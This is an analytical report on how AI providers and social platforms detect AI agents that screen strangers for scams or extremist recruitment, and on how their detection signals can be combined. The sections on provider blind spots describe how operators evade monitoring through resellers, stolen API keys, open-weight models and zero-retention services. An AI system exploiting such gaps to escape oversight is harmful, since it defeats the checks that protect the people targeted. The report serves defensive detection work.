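### How investigators link accounts

An operator may divide a funnel among several accounts, so investigators must work out which accounts belong together. Technical traces are the simplest evidence. OpenAI found that an email address used to register one ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages. Anthropic found the same VPN exit point in two of three related Chinese surveillance cases. An exit point is weaker evidence than an email address because many unrelated customers can share it.

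Working habits can also connect accounts and suggest where their operators are. OpenAI describes a Korean-language group in which many accounts were active during the same narrow periods and each had its own technical task. In another case, OpenAI judged that operators who claimed to represent a Hong Kong company were in mainland China. They wrote in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland but not in Hong Kong, and mostly worked during mainland business hours.

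Sometimes only the content connects accounts. The people who impersonated the Iranian activist did not share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate, but Anthropic found the same working methods in every workspace of their AI agent platform, along with repeated references to a contract and to the same political leadership. In "Wrong Number", the names of the supposed employers similarly linked accounts.

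A link between accounts doesn't prove that every account took part in the operation. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing software for attack drones, and eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. If a provider counted all nine as detected weapons accounts, it would greatly overstate its success. A recruitment funnel could create the same problem if, for instance, its operator hired a web designer who knew nothing about the scam.

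### Lawful services that work the same way

Many organisations have good reasons to let an AI agent ask questions and pass selected people to a human.

| Service | What the agent asks about | Who takes over | Why it resembles a recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales qualification | Budget, needs, authority to buy | Sales representative | It drops people with too little money |
| Job screening | Experience, expected pay, availability | Hiring manager | It collects personal details and rejects most applicants |
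| Political canvassing | Opinions, voting plans, willingness to help | Local organiser | It looks for sympathisers and asks more of them |
| Crisis support | Mood, safety, whether someone is alone | Counsellor | It looks for distress and isolation |
| Anti-extremism service | Grievances, friends, doubts about a group | Support worker | It discusses extremist ideas with people drawn to them |

Crisis and anti-extremism services are the hardest to distinguish from recruiting agents by the questions they ask. Loneliness makes a person a better target for scammers, but it also makes a counsellor's help more urgent. Flagging questions about isolation could therefore lead a provider to cut off a service while someone in danger is using it. Unless harm seems imminent, the provider should ask the customer for an explanation before closing the account.

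The provider can check the system prompt for instructions about disclosure, which help separate legitimate deployments from fraudulent ones. An honest agent should say whom it represents and admit to being an AI when asked. Silence about being an AI is weak evidence of fraud, while an instruction to lie about the organisation is much stronger evidence. An agent that is fully honest about being an AI could still be recruiting for a fake investment company.

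Consent to contact does not reliably distinguish legitimate deployments from scams. Job applicants and people in crisis usually make the first contact, whereas scammers often write to strangers. But Date Bait's victims also made the first contact, by clicking on an advert. They had agreed to talk to a dating service, but not to pay invented fees. Canvassers and sales teams may also lawfully approach people who never asked to hear from them.

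A provider can ask a business customer for proof that its organisation exists. This would stop some impostors, such as the scammers who posed as hiring managers from real companies. It would work less well against a front organisation with real staff, such as the "Social Research Center" that the Russian operators ran in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of OpenAI's findings, the center's local employees didn't know they were working for a Russian group. They could have answered a provider's questions sincerely.

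The most useful fact is probably where the agent sends people. A crisis service should pass them to a counsellor at an address or number it publishes, and tell them that a human is taking over. The invented agent passes them to a human who keeps using the same name and hides the change. The provider can compare the destination in the instructions with the organisation's public contact details, although small businesses also use ordinary messaging accounts. With an extremist group, the address may be genuine and the agent may be honest about who it represents. The provider would then have to judge the group itself, which may hold radical views without breaking any law.

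Checking these facts together would make a pattern detector much more useful. Suppose 2,020 of a provider's customers use agents to screen people and pass some of them to humans, and 20 of these customers are running scams. A detector that recognised the pattern perfectly would flag all 2,020, so its precision would be only 1%. If checks on the organisation and the destination cleared 95% of the lawful services and mistakenly cleared 10% of the scams, 100 lawful services and 18 scams would remain. Precision would rise to 15%, which is high enough to decide whom to investigate but far too low for automatic bans.

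Some customers do both deceptive and legitimate work. A Kenyan marketer used the same template, word for word, for deceptive political posts and for promoting shops. Anthropic identified the operation after a tip from OpenAI. Neither a genuine client list nor a pattern of mass-produced posts would have been enough to establish whether abuse was taking place.

### Where the provider loses sight of the funnel

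Open-weight models create the largest gap in what providers can see, although a provider sometimes sees part of the preparation. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a national surveillance platform that then ran on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the design work but did not affect the platform already in use. If someone built a recruitment agent this way, the provider would see them writing the software but would not see the agent contacting people.

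Resellers make it harder to identify the operator. The dating-app studio reached Claude through services in China that resell access and rotate accounts. In a case involving virus research, Anthropic found a single account that relayed tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. A detector that scored the account as a whole could miss one customer's funnel among the other customers' messages, or flag all of the customers because of it.

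Customers may not know which company is processing their messages. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic over ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Users who thought they were talking to Kimi received answers from Claude. Anthropic could read the requests but had no ordinary customer records for the people who wrote them.

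When someone uses a stolen API key, the provider's customer record identifies the key's owner rather than whoever stole it. One criminal group used a company's stolen key for about three weeks.

When an operator splits work between model providers, each provider sees only part of it. The dating-app studio gave separate jobs to models from several companies, and each job could have come from a legitimate app. The split may also hide the handoff to a human, if that human uses a different provider's model.

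Limited retention makes it harder for providers to compare conversations over time. Anthropic found that a platform for virologists had sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic could not see the content. The platform's developers also used Claude outside that service and described academic researchers as their customers, which helped expose the platform. The developers regained access within days of Anthropic's ban, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

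A provider can require more data, but keeping data longer also exposes more lawful conversations to staff, hackers and courts. Account checks, such as verifying a business, reveal less about the people who talk to the agent, but these checks would not have caught the stolen API key or a sincere employee of a front organisation.

### No published error rates for this use

A search of OpenAI's and Anthropic's material found no error rates for detecting recruitment funnels, though a provider may have published some elsewhere.

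The available numbers cover broader categories than first-stage recruitment. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. Since OpenAI counted millions of protective uses a month, the estimate implies at least several hundred thousand uses for scams each month. These are uses rather than users, and one busy scam centre could account for many thousands of them. OpenAI must have classified these uses somehow, but it did not report an error rate.

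Anthropic's review of biological research roughly shows how often a broad search finds lawful work. The company examined 30 days of activity that it associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some could also have helped with weapons. A search for agents that screen strangers would probably find an even larger share of lawful users, because sales and hiring are common.

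Providers could test their detection without waiting for real cases by setting up mock funnels and counting how many their investigators find. They could then run the same detection on lawful sales, canvassing and crisis services that had agreed to take part. The results would be most informative if the investigators didn't know which deployments were tests.

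## What platforms can see and how signals can be combined

A platform can often recognise a recruiting operation from what its accounts do, even if every message looks harmless. In the invented case, each of the ten accounts writes to 1,000 strangers, gets 40 replies and invites four people to the same messaging app. The model provider may see only each account's 40 conversations. Combining the two companies' signals could remove most false alarms, but not if lawful outreach sets off both detectors.

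### Behaviour on a readable platform

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that screened people through public posts. The operators filled Facebook groups with AI-generated religious images and manipulative prompts, and people who responded showed they were receptive. The operators then apparently moved these people to chat groups and websites elsewhere and asked them for donations. Meta could see who responded before any private conversation began.

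Another network, with more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, used similar bait to find targets for gift-card fraud. Its posts contained coded strings, which Meta believes the operators used to track their campaigns. A few devices also controlled a disproportionate number of accounts. Lawful marketers track their posts in much the same way, so the shared devices were probably stronger evidence than the strings.

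User reports are less useful at this stage. People have often mistaken the bait for ordinary spam, so Meta warns that they may never report it. In the hypothetical case, even the 40 people who go on to talk to a human may not complain until they have lost money.

Account age can also mislead. Meta disabled about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, created mainly in Pakistan. It believes someone was storing them until they looked old enough to use. The accounts had done too little for a behavioural detector to judge, but investigators noticed irregularities at registration and Hindi names that no native speaker would use, some of them unpronounceable.

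When an operation uses adverts, as Date Bait did, the platform knows who paid and which audience they chose. Meta (2026) plans for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. Because the target is a share of revenue, many small advertisers could remain unverified. Verification also can't show what happens to people after they click.

According to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*, the company removed 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, 99.9% of them before anyone reported them. The percentage covers only accounts that Meta removed, and neither figure measures how many fake accounts it missed or how many real people lost their accounts by mistake.

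As of August 2026, Meta had not seen criminals or other hostile groups use AI agents on a large scale, so its experience with behavioural signals comes mostly from operations in which people still did much of the work. An agent that writes to thousands of strangers would leave the same traces as these operations, but one that only replies to people who click on an advert would leave fewer.

### What encryption hides

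End-to-end encryption hides the text of a conversation from the company, but not necessarily the fact that it took place. Levy and Robinson point out that some services hold a great deal of data about each user and interaction, while others hold almost nothing. The middle column below therefore describes what a service could record.

| Signal | Company, with encrypted messages | Recipient's phone |
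|---|---|---|
| Number of strangers contacted and share who reply | Visible if the service records it | Only its own conversation |
| Account age and shared devices | Visible if the service records it | Only what the app displays |
| Adverts and public posts | Visible | Visible if the user saw them |
| User reports | Visible, with any messages the user shares | Visible |
| Questions about work or savings | Hidden | Visible |
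| Invitation to another service | Hidden | Visible |
| Same questions in many conversations | Hidden | Hidden |

A detector on the recipient's phone could recover the questions and the invitation. Levy and Robinson add that offenders may modify the app on their own phones to disable the detector, but that a potential victim is very unlikely to use an app modified this way. Scam targets should also be unlikely to use one, but someone who has come to support an extremist group might do so to keep the contact secret.

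The company could spot the same questions in many conversations only if several people shared their messages. For example, if three people reported an invitation to the same account, the company could compare their chats without reading the other 397.

Meta uses a version of this approach on Messenger. When a chat with a new contact shows signs of a common scam, such as a suspicious job offer, the app warns the user and asks whether they want to send recent messages for AI review. Meta is also testing warnings on Facebook friend requests, for instance when two people have few mutual friends or the other account lists a different country. Meta can check these signs before the first message, but they also fit a new colleague or a relative abroad, so the warning can only advise caution.

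On WhatsApp, Meta shows a safety overview when someone outside a user's contacts adds them to an unfamiliar group. The user can leave without opening the chat, and the app silences the group's notifications until the user decides to stay. Meta can do this without judging whether the inviter is a scammer or an AI.

### Detecting machine-written messages

A platform that can read messages might instead look for text written by a language model, but detectors need more text than a greeting provides. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that a threshold chosen to wrongly flag 1% of human-written passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) can have a very different error rate at 20 tokens.

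To see why, suppose a simplified detector averages independent token scores, and human writing has the same average score at every length. Averages over 20 tokens then vary about 3.2 times as much as averages over 200. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the longer human-written passages would flag about 23% of the shorter ones. If human scores also shift with length, the false positive rate may fall instead, but the detector then misses more machine-written text.

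*How Short Is Too Short?* proposes that a detector should answer "not enough text" when a passage is too short to judge. It also cites a 2026 comparison of 13 detectors in which false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, partly because the detectors reacted to editing style. Detectors are also known to mistake people writing in a second language for AI, a serious drawback on a service where strangers from different countries meet.

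Researchers studying Reddit have run into the same limit. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) scored only texts of at least 250 tokens, or very roughly 190 English words, and set a detection threshold of 0.99 to avoid false positives. Most of the invented agent's messages would be shorter than 250 tokens. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested its detector on text from four language models and found that the detector did not reliably recognise machine-written comments.

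Platforms also need much lower false positive rates than researchers often allow. *NormDetect* (2026) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable rate and requires a detector to stay within the limit in every section of a site. Several of the detectors it examined flagged too many human posts in some sections. On certain altered posts, one detector's true positive rate fell from 75.5% to between 2.0% and 4.2%. Normalizing the text, or cleaning it up before detection, fixed this weakness, but with that step alone the detector still missed half of the machine-written text.

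A threshold that works on one site may fail on another. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of disaster posts, notes that scores vary with the platform, the length of the text and the model that wrote it. The study therefore collected 6,000 separate texts to set new thresholds.

Text that a person and a model write together is even harder to detect. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a test of Chinese text, detectors limited to a 1% false positive rate generally did worse when a model had rewritten a person's draft or filled in parts of it. Raising the limit to 5% or 10% improved detection, but the difficult kinds of collaboration remained difficult. Scam-compound workers who paste rough messages into ChatGPT produce this kind of text.

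Some evidence suggests that specialised detectors can handle social media better. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) trained classifiers on matched human and AI messages and reports high accuracy on real-world data that differed from the training set, but a false positive rate can't be worked out from accuracy alone.

A platform can also pool an account's messages. If one of the ten invented accounts holds 40 chats and sends 20 messages of 20 tokens in each, it produces 16,000 tokens, far more than the Reddit studies required for a single text. But repeating the same greeting adds no new evidence, and the account sends most of this text only after people have started to reply.

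### Detecting coordinated accounts

Tests can overstate how well bot detectors work because of the genuine accounts used for comparison. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), many benchmarks pick these accounts at random, and a random user is usually much less active than a bot, so a detector can score well just by recognising high activity. The paper recommends testing on very active people who show no signs of coordination, on data from a later period, and on a different platform.

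Even that test would be too easy for a detector of recruiters. The most similar innocent accounts belong to sales teams and campaign volunteers, who are active and coordinated. They may share an office, a script and a list of people to contact. A detector should be able to distinguish recruiters from these teams before anyone trusts its error rate.

The paper also warns against training a detector on its own outputs. If the detector wrongly flags a minority community and is then trained on those flags, it may become more confident in the mistake.

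### Automated accounts with other purposes

Even proof that an AI runs an account doesn't prove that the account is recruiting. Sago, a chatbot that Mythos Labs operates on WhatsApp and Messenger, reaches people in Southeast Asia through targeted adverts. They send it suspicious messages, and it tells them whether they may be facing a scam. If they have already lost money, it refers them to government services. The first part of Date Bait also consisted of adverts, an AI conversation and a referral elsewhere.

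Mythos Labs runs a second chatbot for people who search Meta's services for ways to join the Yahoo Boys, a criminal network based mainly in Nigeria. The chatbot talks at length with people drawn to crime, as a criminal recruiter would, but tries to dissuade them.

A perfect detector of AI accounts would flag both chatbots. It would also miss every recruiter who types by hand.

### Takedowns by platforms and model providers

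In the best-documented case of cooperation between a platform and a model provider, WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI disrupted the "Wrong Number" fake-job scam, linked to Cambodian scam centres, in 2025. OpenAI contributed what it had seen in ChatGPT and what it had learned from the text message its investigator received. WhatsApp could act on the accounts people were sent to after that text.

Neither company says how many accounts it removed because of the other's information. WhatsApp's 6.8 million bans in the first half of 2025 covered scam centres in general, so they don't measure the success of this operation.

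In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it and Meta had each shared information that contributed to further investigations and bans. One case in the report shows that a model provider can see how scammers respond to a platform's ban. After WhatsApp banned their investment groups, the scammers used OpenAI's models to write messages blaming a competitor for false reports, in an attempt to keep their targets' trust.

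The exchange also worked in the opposite direction in the Cambodian case that OpenAI published in July 2026, where WhatsApp supplied the first lead. OpenAI then found and banned the ChatGPT accounts, and sent further indicators to other companies and the authorities. The scammers' own messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets.

| Case | Platform's known part | OpenAI's known part |
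|---|---|---|
| Fake jobs, 2025 | WhatsApp and Meta disrupted activity on their apps | Banned ChatGPT accounts and traced the scam's messages |
| Fake investment groups, 2025 | WhatsApp banned the groups | Banned ChatGPT accounts and saw the scammers' response |
| Several kinds of scam, 2026 | WhatsApp supplied the lead | Banned ChatGPT accounts and shared indicators |

In larger operations, platforms have worked with police and other companies. Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026) describes one from March 2026, which followed a similar operation in December that removed 59,000 accounts, Pages and groups. In May, Meta removed more than 1.4 million in an operation with the US Department of Justice and the Thai police. Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts, Coinbase froze more than $3 million in cryptocurrency, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet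 kits, and the police made 63 arrests. None of the contributions Meta lists came from records of AI conversations.

A smaller case gives better evidence that outside information can lead to earlier detection. The National Elder Fraud Coordination Center gave Meta email addresses linked to fraud, which helped Meta find more than 2,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts run mainly from Ghana and Nigeria. Most of the accounts' activity on Meta's services was only preparation for fraud on other sites. With the addresses as context, Meta could remove the accounts while they were still trying to engage people, before the fraud took place.

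### Exchanges between companies

None of the three best-known permanent exchanges was designed for an AI agent that screens adults and passes them to a scammer.

| Exchange | Who belongs | What members share |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern | 35 technology and financial companies | Web links, file fingerprints, keywords and account details about child sexual exploitation |
| GIFCT's Signals Community of Practice | Members of GIFCT and companies preparing to join | Knowledge of terrorist threats, detection and ways to share information |
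| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Model weaknesses, threats to models and dangerous capabilities |

Lantern, run by the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, is the closest thing to a working early-warning system. According to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*, members can report repeated unwanted contact with minors and attempts to move them to another service. OpenAI is a member, so a model provider and social platforms already share a channel. Financial companies can receive signals but not send them, and police, governments, charities and researchers can't join.

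Behavioural reports make up very little of what Lantern members exchange. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals that year, of which 96% were web links or file fingerprints. Only 6,941 (0.7%) were account details. Across all types, 2,375 signals concerned grooming. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse a decline in shared account details because several details about one offender give other companies a better chance of finding a match.

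In one case, Twitch shared signals that led Meta to a man who appeared to be exploiting several boys, partly through an Instagram account on which he posed as a teenage girl. UK police later arrested him. Overall, Lantern's signals contributed to action against at least 31,504 accounts in 2025. Members also deleted 44,210 signals, but this number can't be used as an error rate because some of those signals had reached the end of their storage period.

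GIFCT, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, is at an earlier stage. Its *Year Six Working Groups* describes the Signals Community as a forum where companies learn about detection and sharing. In August 2026 it was still exploring what members needed, according to *Bridging Sectors* by Fink and Lebsack (2026), who work for GIFCT. They argue that behaviour is becoming a more reliable sign than ideology alone. GIFCT's established database holds fingerprints of known terrorist material, so a new, friendly conversation would not match anything in it.

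The Frontier Model Forum connects the companies most likely to provide the model an operator uses. However, its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines threats as attempts to access or manipulate the models themselves. That definition excludes a scammer who uses a model for translation, but it would cover a technique for defeating a model's safeguards, even if a scammer had invented it.

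FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet also planned to use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to steal their technology. Evidently, they can share information about hostile customers when their own products are at risk. VOX-Pol recommends regular channels between AI developers and social media companies to deal with extremist use of AI.

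Meta exchanges information about scams with more than 95 partners through a programme called FIRE, partly over the Global Signal Exchange. PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis* says that the Global Signal Exchange dates from October 2024 and tracks more than 380 million signals. A signal about a Telegram account to which an AI agent sends promising targets would fit better there than in Lantern.

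### Legal limits and shared mistakes

Privacy law limits when a company can pass on information about a user. Lantern's members may share a signal only if the law and their published terms allow it, the signal relates to a breach of their rules on child sexual exploitation, and sharing is necessary and proportionate. A first-stage recruiter agent that has only asked strangers about their work may have broken no rule yet, so a company would struggle to meet a similar standard for sharing signals about it.

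Competition law matters because many members are rivals, who could use an exchange to reveal business plans to each other or jointly shut out a customer. The Frontier Model Forum therefore restricts what its members share and how they may use it. It also warns that uncertainty about the law discourages companies from sharing.

Sharing signals can also spread mistakes. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) lists poorly supported signals and the lack of a standard definition of grooming among the risks. BSR notes that if several companies close a person's accounts because of one mistaken signal, that person has to appeal to each company separately. The Tech Coalition requires members to investigate for themselves and doesn't offer automatic enforcement, but BSR found in 2023 that some members might act on signals without checking them.

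If three companies close an account after receiving the same signal, their decisions are not independent. A company that later counted those closures as further evidence would be counting the same signal, and any mistake in it, several times.

### Combining two signals

Suppose a social network has a million accounts, 100 of which are first-stage recruiters, and the platform flags accounts that write to unusually many strangers. Suppose this catches 80% of the recruiters and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 accounts. The platform then has 80 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, a precision of about 0.8%.

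The platform then asks a model provider whether each flagged account belongs to an agent that screens people. The provider's detector catches 70% of recruiters and has a false positive rate of 1%. Assume that the companies can match accounts correctly and that the platform acts only when both detectors flag an account.

If the detectors make their errors independently, the provider confirms 70% of the 80 recruiters, which is 56. It wrongly confirms 1% of the 9,999 innocent accounts, or about 100. Precision rises to 56 out of 156, or 36%.

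The platform's and the provider's errors will probably not be independent, because a lawful sales team writes to many strangers and also uses an agent to screen them. Suppose such teams make up so many of the platform's false alarms that the provider wrongly flags half of the same accounts. About 5,000 innocent accounts then remain flagged, and precision is only 1.1%. The second check barely helps, and it drops 24 of the recruiters the platform had found.

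| Share of the platform's false alarms that the provider repeats | Recruiters flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1%, independent errors | 56 | 100 | 36% |
| 10% | 56 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 56 | 5,000 | 1.1% |

The general rule uses odds, meaning the number of correct flags divided by the number of false ones:

odds after both checks = odds after the first × (share of flagged recruiters confirmed / share of flagged innocent accounts confirmed)

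With independent errors, the multiplier is 0.70/0.01, or 70. If the provider repeats half of the false alarms, it is 0.70/0.50, or 1.4. If the provider confirmed innocent accounts as often as recruiters, the multiplier would be 1 and the second check would add no information.

In the 10% row, the correlation between the two detectors' errors on innocent accounts is only about 0.09, yet ten times as many innocent accounts remain as with independent errors. Companies should therefore measure the overlap on real sales, campaign and support accounts, because it can't be calculated from each detector's separate false positive rate.

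A second signal is useful only if it separates recruiters from the lawful services that also trigger the first. Shared devices or a high message count would add little to the platform's original flag, because a sales office may have both. Instructions to lie about the organisation, or a destination that the organisation doesn't acknowledge, should be much rarer in lawful outreach.

The provider's check also works only if the operator uses that provider. If half of the 100 recruiters run on open-weight models, the provider can confirm at most 28 instead of 56, and precision falls from 36% to 22% even with independent errors. When the provider doesn't confirm an account, the platform should treat that as missing information, because the result would be the same for a recruiter running on a self-hosted model as for an innocent person.
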